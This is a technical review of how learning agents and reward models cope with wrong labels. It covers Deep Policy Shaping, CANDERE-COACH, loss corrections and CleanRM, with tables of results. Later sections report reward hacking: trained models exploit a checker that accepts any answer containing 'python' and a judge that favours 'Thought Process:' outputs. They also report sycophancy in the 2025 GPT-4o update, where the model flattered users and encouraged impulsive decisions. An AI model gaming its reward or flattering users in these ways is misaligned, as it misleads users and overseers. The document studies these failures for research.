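Researchers can narrow down the cause by having teachers label recorded moves again. If someone labels the same clip differently within a few minutes, the likely causes are slips and borderline cases. If they're consistent within each session but change between sessions, their standard has probably changed. The agent's progress may not be the reason, since standards also shifted among the people who judged Yu and colleagues' robot clips twice.

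## Learning a policy from noisy labels with neural networks

Methods that count labels, such as Advise, only work if the agent keeps returning to the same states. A robot arm almost never repeats a state, because its joint angles and speeds can take any value. After 1,000 labels, it will probably have one label for each of 1,000 different states, and none for the state it is in now.

A neural network can generalize from a label in one state to similar states. It takes the state as a list of numbers and calculates a probability for each action, using the same weights for every state, so changing the weights to fit one label also changes the probabilities in similar states.

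Wrong labels are harder to correct in this setting. In the small Pac-Man game, further labels on the same move can outvote a mistake. When every state has only one label, only labels on similar states can outvote it, but a large network can learn to tell even very similar states apart. If it trains for long enough, it can memorise every label, including the wrong ones.

Networks usually learn the general pattern in the labels before they fit the mistakes. Correct labels on similar states agree, so they push the weights in the same direction, while random mistakes push them in different directions and mostly cancel. Once the network fits the pattern, the labels that still disagree with its predictions are mostly mistakes. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports two such phases in a language model that learned to solve maths problems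 by trial and error, with an answer key that was wrong for half of the problems. At first, the model improved about equally on all problems. Later, it kept improving on the problems whose answers in the key were correct and fell behind on the others.

Wrong labels do more harm when the network reuses a small set of labels. Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, tested Deep COACH, the neural network version of COACH, on balancing a pole on a moving cart. It slowly learned the task from an unlimited supply of new labels, even when 40 percent of them were wrong, but its performance declined during training when it had only 1,000 labels to reuse.

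### Deep Policy Shaping

Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz adapted Advise to states that don't recur. They present their algorithm, Deep Policy Shaping, in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)* (2021) and describe it more fully in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*. The algorithm treats whether an action is good as a hidden variable and assumes that each label is correct with probability C. Its network has a separate output for each action, so several actions can be good in the same state.

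Let y be the network's probability that the labelled action is good. A "good" label can then be a correct label on a good action or a mistake on a bad one, and a "bad" label the reverse:

P("good") = yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)

P("bad") = y(1 − C) + (1 − y)C

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss −ln P(label), where the label is the one the teacher gave. At C = 1 this is the ordinary loss for yes/no predictions, and at C = 0.5 the labels have no effect.

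C determines how strongly a label affects the network. The table shows the effect of one "bad" label, measured as the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds that the action is good.

| Network's probability that the action is good | Pull at C = 1 | Pull at C = 0.75 | Pull at C = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

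With the ordinary loss, a label affects the network most when it contradicts a confident prediction, which is how the network memorises mistaken labels. At C = 0.75, a label that contradicts a confident prediction has almost no effect.

The objective doesn't rule out memorisation, though. If a state has one "good" label and no similar neighbours, then for any C above 0.5 the loss keeps falling until y reaches 1, whereas Advise with C = 0.75 would stop at 0.75. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the network can still fit wrong labels, and they reduce the effect by keeping its outputs within a band around 0.5 that narrows over time. In their experiments, the band took between about 23,000 and 231,000 steps to halve in width. They also use an ensemble, with several sets of outputs on a shared base, because ensembles give better estimates of uncertainty.

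To choose an action, the agent combines the network's outputs with the action probabilities of an ordinary learner, as Advise does. The ordinary learner in the experiments was a deep Q-network, which predicts Q-values from the state.

The task was to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to a target, with a reward only when the tip was very close. The teacher was a deep Q-network that had already learned the task. It labelled an action good if the action's Q-value was within 2.5 percent of the best one, and a fixed share of the labels were then reversed at random. The teacher labelled one action in ten for the first 10,000 steps, or about 1,000 actions in total.

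Wei and colleagues compared the method with DQN-TAMER, which combines predicted labels with Q-values but has no error model. The table shows the change in the area under the learning curve relative to the same learner without labels. "Tuned" means the best of ten random choices of settings such as the learning rate, and "untuned" means the average over 100 random choices.

| Correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping, tuned | DQN-TAMER, tuned | Deep Policy Shaping, untuned | DQN-TAMER, untuned |
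|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +35% | +25% | +16% | +5% |
| 75% | +15% | +1% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | +6% | +11% | −2% | −6% |

The untuned figures are closer to what a user could expect, because few teachers would label ten training runs so that a programmer can pick the best settings. Of the untuned figures, only the 16 percent gain and the 6 percent loss differed significantly from learning without labels.

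It is unclear how much the error model contributed to Deep Policy Shaping's lead over DQN-TAMER. With perfect labels, the error model makes no difference to the loss, yet Deep Policy Shaping was 11 percent ahead without tuning. Its lead was only 4 to 5 percent with wrong labels, where an error model should help most. Wei and colleagues didn't run the same network on the wrong labels with C fixed at 1, which would have shown how much the error model helped. They also always gave the agent the true C and left testing wrong values to future work.

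### CANDERE-COACH

Li and colleagues try to remove wrong labels before the policy learns from them. A second network, the classifier, predicts which label each action should get, and the agent rejects the labels that disagree most with its predictions:

1. The teacher labels an action at regular intervals, and the agent stores the label with the state and action.
2. The agent draws a batch of stored labels and calculates the loss of each, −ln(p), where p is the classifier's probability for the label the teacher gave.
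3. It keeps the labels with the lowest loss, as a share 1 − ε of the batch. If the error rate is 0.3, it keeps 70 percent.
4. It takes a preset number of labels with the highest loss and reverses them, since the opposite of a wrong label is right.
5. It trains the policy on the kept and reversed labels with the COACH update. It trains the classifier on the same labels.

For example, if the classifier gives a 0.9 probability that pushing the cart left is good, a "good" label on that push has a loss of 0.11 and a "bad" label has a loss of 2.30, so the agent would reject the "bad" label first.

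The classifier needs some training on the task before it can detect suspicious labels, so Li and colleagues first train it on a few labels without errors. They sample a few states and label the right action in each as good and all the others as bad. In Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task, 20 to 25 such examples were enough to beat Deep COACH. They used 12 in Door Key, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and 150 in Lunar Lander, where it must land a spacecraft.

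All the labels came from a program that had learned each task. It labeled an action good only if it would have chosen that action, and each label had the same chance of being reversed. The agent received no reward from the environment and could collect at most 1,000 labels in Cart Pole and 5,000 in Lunar Lander. Deep COACH had the same number of labels, including the same number of error-free ones.

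| Task | 30 percent wrong labels | 40 percent wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Learned well, while Deep COACH was unstable | Learned, but unstably, while Deep COACH failed |
| Door Key | Better than Deep COACH | Better than Deep COACH |
| Lunar Lander | Passed the 200 points that count as success, while Deep COACH didn't | Better than Deep COACH, but below 200 points |

At 20 percent label noise, the filter made little difference in Cart Pole and Door Key, because Deep COACH could also learn without it if it started with the error-free labels.

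Reversing labels was essential in the harder tasks. When the agent only discarded suspicious labels, it did no better than Deep COACH in Door Key with 30 percent errors, and worse in Lunar Lander. The classifier learns from labels it helped select, so its mistakes can reinforce themselves.

But the classifier has to keep learning, because the agent keeps reaching states unlike those in the starting examples. In Cart Pole with 30 percent errors and 25 starting examples, about 70 percent of the labels that a fixed classifier let through were correct, no better than without a filter. When the classifier kept learning, the figure rose to about 95 percent. The method tolerated 10 or 20 percent errors in the starting examples, but its performance began to decline at 30 percent, so someone has to supply a few very reliable labels.

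### Weighting compared with filtering

CANDERE-COACH's filter needs an assumed error rate to decide how many labels to keep. If the assumed rate is 30 percent but the teacher mislabels only 10 percent, at least two thirds of the rejected labels are correct. If the assumed rate is 10 percent but the teacher mislabels 30 percent, at least 22 percent of the kept labels are wrong.

A filter can also reject correct labels because they are unusual. In Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man game, moving next to the ghost is usually dangerous, but following close behind it is safe. Suppose a network has learned the general rule and assigns a 0.1 probability that following the ghost is good. If a knowledgeable teacher presses "good", CANDERE-COACH would probably discard the label or even reverse it, which would strengthen the network's mistake. In Deep Policy Shaping with C = 0.75, the label would still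 move the network's estimate in the right direction, with a gradient about a sixth as large as in ordinary training. Several such labels could gradually correct the network.

The published results don't show which approach works better overall. With 40 percent wrong labels, Deep Policy Shaping without tuning did slightly worse than learning without labels, while CANDERE-COACH still learned something in all three tasks. But Deep Policy Shaping was compared with an agent that could learn from reward, and CANDERE-COACH with one that had only the noisy labels and a few clean ones.

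If there is a reliable reward, a filter can use it instead of an error rate. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz describe one such filter, REPaIR, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*. It records the highest total reward the agent has earned in any attempt that included a given labelled action. A "good" label is credible if that reward was high, and a "bad" label is credible if it was low. The agent keeps credible labels, reverses the least credible and ignores the rest.

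They tested REPaIR on a simulated sorting task with a teacher who was always right in some states and always wrong in others. At each of six levels of label quality, Advise with REPaIR did at least as well as Advise alone for more than half of the values of C they tried. But REPaIR keeps a separate record for every state, so like Advise, it has trouble when states don't recur. *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2023) introduces another reward-based filter that doesn't need to know the teacher's skill in advance.

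### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly replaced human teachers with AI judges or answer keys. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) trained an agent to operate a computer through its screen, using an AI judge to classify each task as completed or not from the final screenshot. They measured the judge's false-good and false-bad rates on a separate set of tasks and used them to correct the reward. Compared with using the judge's verdicts directly, this raised the success rate from 14.9 to 20.3 percent on Mac tasks, 35.7 to 44.2 percent on Windows and 41.8 to 43.2 percent on Linux.

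The reason for the gain isn't obvious. For each operating system, the correction subtracts one constant from every verdict and divides the result by another, so it doesn't change which behaviours earn more on average. Sumyk and Kosovan note that such a change shouldn't affect their training method on average, although the scale of the rewards can affect the stability of training in practice.

Corrections of this kind seem to help less when errors depend on the question. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a language model on maths problems with an answer key that was half wrong. A wrong entry in the key causes the same answers to be marked incorrectly every time, much like a teacher's mistaken belief. Five improved training methods, including one that corrects for error rates, did about as well as ordinary training.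 All scored over three percentage points lower than ordinary training with a correct key.

Zhu and Kang also questioned earlier reports that models can learn from entirely wrong answers, because at least 16 percent of the supposedly wrong answers in that data were right. Real human mistakes also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang had to correct 372 answers in a sample of 600 database questions, and models trained on the original answers were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

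Filters have a similar weakness. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a filter called RIME on comparisons between pairs of robot movements. Like CANDERE-COACH, RIME looks for labels that disagree with a network's predictions. When 40 percent of the labels were wrong, a simulated running robot scored 309 if the errors were random, but only 2 if they fell on the pairs that the network was least able to tell apart. Across the error types and rates they tried on this robot, RIME was the best of four methods in only 6 percent of cases, even though the other three had no filter.

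Errors can also do little harm when the two options are nearly the same. In the same study, an AI teacher got 46 percent of its comparisons wrong in Cart Pole, and the agent still learned the task. Most of the mistakes were between nearly identical images. The same share of random errors made the agent fail completely.

Yang and colleagues propose replacing a label with the model's own most common answer if that answer has stayed the same over earlier rounds and the model has been giving it increasingly often. Their method needs neither an error rate nor a set of clean labels. With half of the labels wrong, it raised the average score on six maths tests from 36.1 to 44.9. The wrong labels in that experiment were strings the model would almost never produce, so they wasted training without rewarding wrong answers. The method also helped when the wrong labels were mistakes the model did make,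 but it depends on the model favouring the right answer before it has memorised the wrong one.

Experiments with people are rarer and mostly use other kinds of feedback, such as the numerical ratings in *Pref-GUIDE*. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used brain recordings from 12 people to estimate whether they had just seen a robot make a mistake. For some of them, the estimates were barely better than chance. Even so, a simulated arm that learned from these estimates and a simple task reward often performed nearly as well as one trained with a detailed, hand-designed reward. The recordings came from an earlier experiment with a different robot task, so nobody was reacting to the arm as it learned. In a related experiment, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports that learning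 was fastest when the brain signals had a small to moderate weight.

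## Training a reward model on noisy labels

A chatbot almost never gives the same answer twice, so most of its answers get one label or none. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts the label. The chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Errors in the labels affect the chatbot through these scores.

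### The average of noisy labels

A "good" label counts as 1 and a "bad" label as 0. People can disagree about an answer without anyone making a mistake, so the answer's true value, y, is the share of people who would call it good if nobody made a mistake. A reward model trained with the usual loss for yes/no predictions learns to predict the average label of similar answers.

Errors turn a share α of the labels that should be good into bad ones, and a share β of the labels that should be bad into good ones. This gives

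average label = (1 − α)y + β(1 − y) = (1 − α − β)y + β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.2. An answer with a true value of 0.7 then has an average label of 0.62, and one with a true value of 0.6 has an average of 0.56. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, but the better answer still scores higher. The same holds for any two answers, as long as α and β are constant and add up to less than 1.

The number of labels needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap, so shrinking the gap from 0.10 to 0.06 multiplies that number by (0.10/0.06)², or about 2.8. The noisy labels also scatter slightly more, which brings the factor to about 3. At the usual 95 percent level, detecting the gap takes about 170 labels per answer without errors and about 510 with them. No chat answer collects that many, so the reward model has to pool labels from similar answers.

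Compressed scores can also affect the chatbot directly. Developers often penalize it for moving too far from the starting model. Shrinking all score differences to 60 percent of their original size has the same effect as making that penalty 1.67 times as strong, unless the training method rescales the scores first. Gupta and Joshi list such penalties and fixed training budgets among the conditions under which random errors lower final accuracy as well as slowing learning.

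### When error rates differ between answers

Suppose another answer has a true value of 0.6, α = 0.05 and β = 0.5. Its β might be this high because the answer is confidently worded and well laid out, so people who don't check it approve of it even when it is wrong. Its average label is 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.77, higher than the better answer's 0.62. Collecting more labels only makes the reward model more likely to rank the two answers in the wrong order. With these error rates, even an answer with a true value of 0.27 would tie with the better one.

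Silence can have the same effect if developers count it as a "bad" label. In the earlier example based on Wang and colleagues' work, people copy 80 percent of the factual answers they like, 5 percent of the chat replies they like, and nothing they dislike. β is therefore 0 for both, but α is 0.2 for facts and 0.95 for chat. A factual answer that 30 percent of people like has an average label of 0.24, while a chat reply that 90 percent like has an average of 0.045.

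The best measurements of how much error rates vary come from automated graders, because researchers can check their grades against known answers. One grader in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 0.6 percent of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter. It also got worse at spotting wrong answers as the model writing them got stronger. Its β rose from 0.32 to 0.83, so a correction based on the first figure would soon have been badly wrong.

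There is less evidence about human labels on chat answers. Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two examples but do not measure it. If a user asks to move a meeting to 10 AM and the assistant writes 2 PM, nearly everyone will see the mistake. But people will differ over whether a reply that offers practical help is better than one that offers sympathy, so some of the "errors" in those labels may be different preferences.

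### A loss that is right on average

If the error rates are known, a reward model can undo their effect. Solving the formula for y gives (average label − β)/(1 − α − β). Since this is linear, the same correction works on each label separately:

corrected label = (label − β)/(1 − α − β).

At 20 percent symmetric error, a "good" label counts as 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and a "bad" one as −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. A truly good answer is labeled "good" 80 percent of the time and "bad" 20 percent of the time, so its value averages 1, while a truly bad answer's value averages 0.

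The general version corrects the loss. Let ℓ(good) be the loss that the reward model's prediction would have if the label were "good", and ℓ(bad) the loss if it were "bad". The corrected loss is

- after a "good" label: [(1 − β) × ℓ(good) − α × ℓ(bad)] / (1 − α − β)
- after a "bad" label: [(1 − α) × ℓ(bad) − β × ℓ(good)] / (1 − α − β).

The corrected loss, averaged over possible labeling errors, equals the loss on the true label. If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, then with binary cross-entropy the correction is equivalent to training on labels of 1.33 and −0.33 instead of 1 and 0.

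Natarajan and colleagues introduced this correction in 2013 for ordinary classification. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) generalizes it to error rates that differ between inputs. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) argues that most such methods need the error rates in advance, and that estimating them requires extra assumptions, clean labels, or several labels per item.

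Even with the right noise rates, the correction gives every label more influence, including the wrong ones, because it moves the label values further apart.

| Symmetric error rate | A "good" label counts as | A "bad" label counts as | Labels needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 3.00 | −2.00 | 25 times |
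| 45% | 5.50 | −4.50 | 100 times |

For the answer with a true value of 0.7, a single label has a variance of 0.21 without errors and 0.65 after correction for a 20 percent error rate. The correction widens the gap between the two answers from 0.06 to 0.10, but it increases the standard deviation of the labels by the same factor, so it does not help if error rates are constant and only the order of the answers matters. It is useful when error rates differ between answers, or when the level of the score matters because developers combine it with other rewards.

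The corrected loss also rewards memorising labels more than the ordinary loss does, because it can fall below zero. For one "good" label with a 20 percent error rate, raising the predicted probability of "good" from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the corrected loss from −0.63 to −1.52, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches 1. Deep Policy Shaping's loss, which mixes the error rate into the prediction instead, levels off as the network becomes confident.

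### Corrected rewards in games

In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) extended the correction to reinforcement learning by applying it to every reward the agent receives. They proved that Q-learning with corrected rewards still converges to the best policy. Their upper bound on the experience needed grows with 1/(1 − α − β)², the factor in the table's last column.

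Their pole-balancing experiment shows why the level of the reward can matter even when errors are equally common everywhere. The agent earns +1 for every step until the pole falls, up to 200 steps, and the researchers changed some of these rewards to −1. If they changed 70 percent of them, each step would bring 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the agent would do best by dropping the pole at once. Subtracting a constant from every score wouldn't matter with one answer per prompt, but here the agent can avoid further losses by ending the game.

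At a noise level of 0.7, a deep Q-network scored 17 with the raw rewards and 186 with corrected ones. When the agent estimated the error rates itself, it scored 189. It treated the most common reward for each action in each state as the true one and counted how often other rewards appeared. This method requires that an action in a given state always earn the same true reward, and that the agent repeat it often enough for the most common observed reward to be the true one.

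The gains were less consistent in five Atari games. With estimated error rates, the correction raised the average score by 84.6 percent at a noise level of 0.1 and by 80.8 percent at 0.3. But in Seaquest, it lowered the score from 409 to 262 at the 0.3 noise level. Wang and colleagues trained only three agents per game, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also suggest mixing raw and corrected rewards, which adds some bias but reduces variance. At 20 percent symmetric error, an equal mix would count a "good" label as 1.17 and a "bad" one as −0.17.

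### CleanRM's rate for every answer

Voting doesn't work for chat answers, because each one has a single label at most. CleanRM, which Pan and colleagues published in October 2026, instead uses a small set of clean labels to estimate a separate α and β for every answer:

1. A network reads each prompt and answer in the noisy data and predicts the two error rates.
2. The method uses these rates to calculate a corrected label for the answer.
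3. It matches the noisy data to the clean data. A match costs more if the two answers are unlike each other or if their labels differ. A technique called optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match the whole set.
4. It adjusts the network's predicted rates to lower this cost, and repeats the first three steps.
5. It trains the reward model on the noisy data with the corrected loss and the estimated rates.

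Suppose 62 percent of the noisy labels on a certain kind of answer are good, compared with 70 percent of the clean labels on similar answers. Error rates of α = β = 0.2 would explain the difference, but so would α = 0.11 and β = 0, or α = 0.29 and β = 0.4, so comparing the averages doesn't show which pair is right. All three pairs give a corrected average of 0.7, though, so the reward model can learn the right score even from the wrong pair. Pan and colleagues prove that the estimated rates approach the true ones, but they assume that the matching works separately for truly good and truly bad answers, which the noisy labels don't identify.

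The experiments used three public collections of rated answers. HelpSteer has helpfulness ratings, UltraFeedback has overall scores from the language model GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has ratings of how harmful each answer is. The ratings were converted to good and bad labels, then 5 percent of the training data was kept clean and errors were added to the rest. The table gives R² on clean test data, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

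| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one symmetric rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Rates per answer, error mixed into the prediction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Strongest rival method (TrainRef) | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM: rates per answer, corrected loss | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

On HelpSteer, a single symmetric rate provides slightly more than half of the gain, and separate rates provide the rest. On the other two sets, separate rates provide most of the gain. The loss in the third row is the same kind that Deep Policy Shaping uses. It did worse than the corrected loss on all three sets, even though the corrected loss tends to memorise labels. Pan and colleagues limited memorisation by stopping training when performance on validation data stopped improving.

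The comparison with one symmetric rate leaves out a natural intermediate case, in which α and β are separate constants. Of the 20 rival methods, the closest to this case is GLC, which uses clean data to estimate one set of error rates for all answers. GLC scored 0.076, 0.422 and 0.702, about the same as the symmetric version, although it also uses a different loss.

The correction was still necessary with a larger language model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, an uncorrected reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.673, lower than the 0.776 scored by a corrected one built on the 8-billion-parameter version.

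On all three datasets, at least one other method had a lower mean absolute error (the average distance between prediction and label) than CleanRM. On HelpSteer, CleanRM's error was 0.163, and ten of the 20 methods it was compared with did better, the best with 0.076. On the other two datasets, its errors were 0.204 and 0.105, compared with 0.157 and 0.075 for the best other method.

Mean absolute error is a poor guide here, though, because it favours overconfident predictions. If 70 percent of similar answers are good, predicting 1 gives an error of 0.30, while the accurate prediction of 0.7 gives 0.42. The published HelpSteer figures also imply that about nine in ten test answers have the same label. A model that gave every answer that label could not tell good answers from bad, yet its error would be about 0.10, lower than CleanRM's.

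The way Pan and colleagues introduced label errors is a more serious limitation. They trained a reward model on the clean data and used its predictions to set the probability of reversing each answer's label. The error rates therefore varied by answer, as CleanRM assumes, and depended on features that a similar network can detect. This favours CleanRM over methods that assume constant error rates. Real errors may depend on things the text doesn't reveal, such as the user's mood or whether they checked a fact.

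The clean labels are also just the original ratings, which contain errors. Someone applying the method to a chat product would have to pay experts for such labels, about 1,850 of them if the clean set were 5 percent of a dataset the size of HelpSteer (roughly 37,000 answers). Fewer may be enough, since R² on UltraFeedback stayed above 0.47 with a fifth of the clean set, even at an error rate of 20 percent.

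Pan and colleagues then trained two chatbots with the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models and tested them on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The table shows the share of responses that another language model rated safe.

| Chatbot and test | No correction | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-8B, FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
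| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

The improvement therefore carries over from the reward model to the chatbots' behaviour. But the judge counted refusals as safe, so a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score. The tests don't show whether the chatbots remained helpful. Pan and colleagues also trained the chatbots for only 20 updates, partly to keep them from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

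### Constant errors and errors a policy can exploit

Longer training gives a policy more time to find such flaws. Studies of automated graders show how much this matters, because researchers can control the graders' errors exactly. These graders replace the reward model and mark each answer right or wrong.

When the errors are random, the results mostly follow the formula for the average label. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, learning reversed once J = 1 − α − β turned negative. The model solved 12.8 percent of programming problems before training. Training raised this to 18.6 percent with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 (J = 0.7), but lowered it to 0.16 percent with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6 (J = −0.1). The experiments lasted two passes through the data, which was too short to test their theory that errors merely delay learning as long as J is positive.

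The damage from a given error rate can depend on how the errors are grouped. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a model wrote several programs for each task and learned from how their scores compared. Reversing all the scores for 10 percent of tasks lowered the best result from 0.900 to 0.891, while reversing the scores of 10 percent of individual programs lowered it to 0.864. When every score for a task is reversed, that task trains the model in exactly the wrong direction, but the correctly scored tasks outweigh it. Individual errors distort the comparisons within many more tasks.

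Researchers disagree about how much error is tolerable. In the same paper, reversing whole groups up to 20 percent of the time reduced performance by less than one percentage point on average, though the uncertainty range includes losses of more than four points. Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment in which a model scored 72.0 percent on a maths test after training with reversed rewards on 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. But a different model collapsed at 30 percent, although the theory predicts only slower learning. Zhu and Kang found no safe level of error. Their maths model lost 1.5 points when 10 percent of the answer key was wrong, and 9.8 points when all of it was.

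The studies conflict partly because the researchers define errors differently. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* draws new random errors each time a task comes up, so no wrong answer keeps earning reward. Zhu and Kang used mistakes a model had made as their wrong answer keys and kept them the same throughout training. The model found these answers easily and earned 149 percent more reward from the wrong key than from the right one. The studies also used different tasks and models, so the type of error may not explain the whole difference.

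Errors do the most harm when the policy can reliably trigger them. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the trained model solved 0.6 percent of arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6 percent when trained with an accurate checker. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a language model judge tended to approve phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and 94 percent of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Unlike random errors, these errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn to exploit, which is easier than solving the problem.

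### Thumbs-up labels in the GPT-4o update

People's labels can contain exploitable errors too. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

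OpenAI considers these labels useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In the two-rate model, this means α is low. The problem was with the thumbs-up, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, which makes β higher for a flattering answer than for a candid one. Many users share this bias, so adding more users doesn't average it out as it would random errors. The labels may accurately record what people enjoyed and be wrong only as judgements of whether the answer was good for them.

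The new reward also competed with an older one. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose a candid answer scores 0.10 higher than a flattering one on the primary reward, but the flattering answer scores 0.15 higher on predicted thumbs-up. The flattering answer then gets the higher combined score when predicted thumbs-up has more than 40 percent of the weight. Correcting all the labels with the same α and β would make the problem worse by increasing the flattering answer's advantage on predicted thumbs-up.

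The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed, and it gives no measurements that separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from that of the other changes.

OpenAI missed the problem before the release partly because its checks relied on similar judgements. It had tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. These users liked the new model. A clean set drawn from the same reactions would have had the same bias, so CleanRM could not have corrected it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because the users' reactions were positive.

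In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when tests with users look good.

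## Testing with simulated and human teachers

To test whether an agent can learn despite wrong labels, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. They rarely know this with human teachers, because the right label depends on what the person wants. Most researchers therefore write a program to act as the teacher. They take a task that already has a reward, hide the reward from the agent and program the teacher to label the agent's behaviour based on it. They can set how often the program gives a wrong label, and they use the hidden reward to measure how well the trained agent performs.

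Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of standard tests on this idea, partly because people answer too slowly for researchers to compare many methods. Metz and colleagues add that others can reproduce simulated labels exactly. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, trained simulated robots ten times per task, using 5,000 comparisons per run on some tasks. At ten seconds per comparison, a person would need about 14 hours for one such run. Their test with people used five volunteers, one task and 400 comparisons per run. The volunteers also saw the total reward of each movement, which probably made their answers more like a simulated teacher's.

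### Kinds of simulated mistake

Lee and colleagues designed their simulated teachers to make comparisons. Kim and colleagues adapted them in 2026 to give good/bad labels. Their program gives each 50-step stretch of robot movement a score S between 0 and 1, and the correct label is "good" if S is above 0.5. For each label, the program then picks one of five kinds of error at random.

| Kind of error | What the program does | Milder setting | Harsher setting |
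|---|---|---|---|
| Random flip | Reverses the correct label with a fixed probability | 10% | 20% |
| Error in close cases | Says "good" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(S − 0.5))) | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
| Short-sightedness | Gives each step only a fraction of the next step's weight | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Skipped label | Drops the label with a fixed probability | 10% | 25% |
| Undecided | Replaces the label with 0.5 if S is this close to the threshold | 0.1 | 0.2 |

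In this table, β sets how sharply the error rate falls as the score moves away from the threshold; it is not the false-good rate. At β = 20, the program is wrong 12 percent of the time for a score of 0.6 and 0.03 percent of the time for a score of 0.9. The values Kim and colleagues used are far too small to make errors rare away from the threshold. At β = 1, the program labels even a perfect movement good only 62 percent of the time.

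The short-sighted teacher mostly judges the end of the movement. At a setting of 0.9, the last ten of the 50 steps carry about 65 percent of the weight. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) instead calls this teacher "amnesic" and uses "myopic" for one who mostly judges the beginning.

The two studies also differ in how labels are skipped. In *B-Pref*, the teacher skips a comparison when both movements are poor, so a missing label is informative. Kim and colleagues drop labels at random, so a learner can't gain anything by interpreting the missing ones.

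Lee and colleagues varied one kind of error at a time, so their results show the effect of each. The two methods they tested still performed well with skipped and undecided answers, which even improved performance on a hard task with a four-legged robot. Wrong answers often made both methods perform poorly. Kim and colleagues mixed all five kinds of error, so their experiment doesn't show which reduced performance the most.

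Randomly reversed comparisons alone can make a method fail. In a task where a robot arm presses a button, Cao and colleagues found that an existing method succeeded 16 percent of the time with 10 percent of comparisons reversed, and 2.3 percent of the time with 15 percent reversed. When they added a rough hand-designed reward, success rose to 98.8 and 46 percent, respectively.

A simulated teacher can also copy the error rate from a trial with people. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* did this with the Mountain Car students, who were right about half the time and labelled 26.86 percent of steps. It also simulated a "pessimistic" teacher with half the students' accuracy and half their labelling rate. But this teacher, who is right only 24 percent of the time, is more informative than one who guesses, because a learner can reverse the labels.

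### Errors that depend on the behaviour

People probably make more mistakes on some behaviours than on others. In their 2026 study of comparisons, Li and colleagues simulated several such patterns to test the label filter RIME. The paper that introduced the filter, *RIME* (2024), instead defines a mistaken teacher as one that reverses each answer with the same probability.

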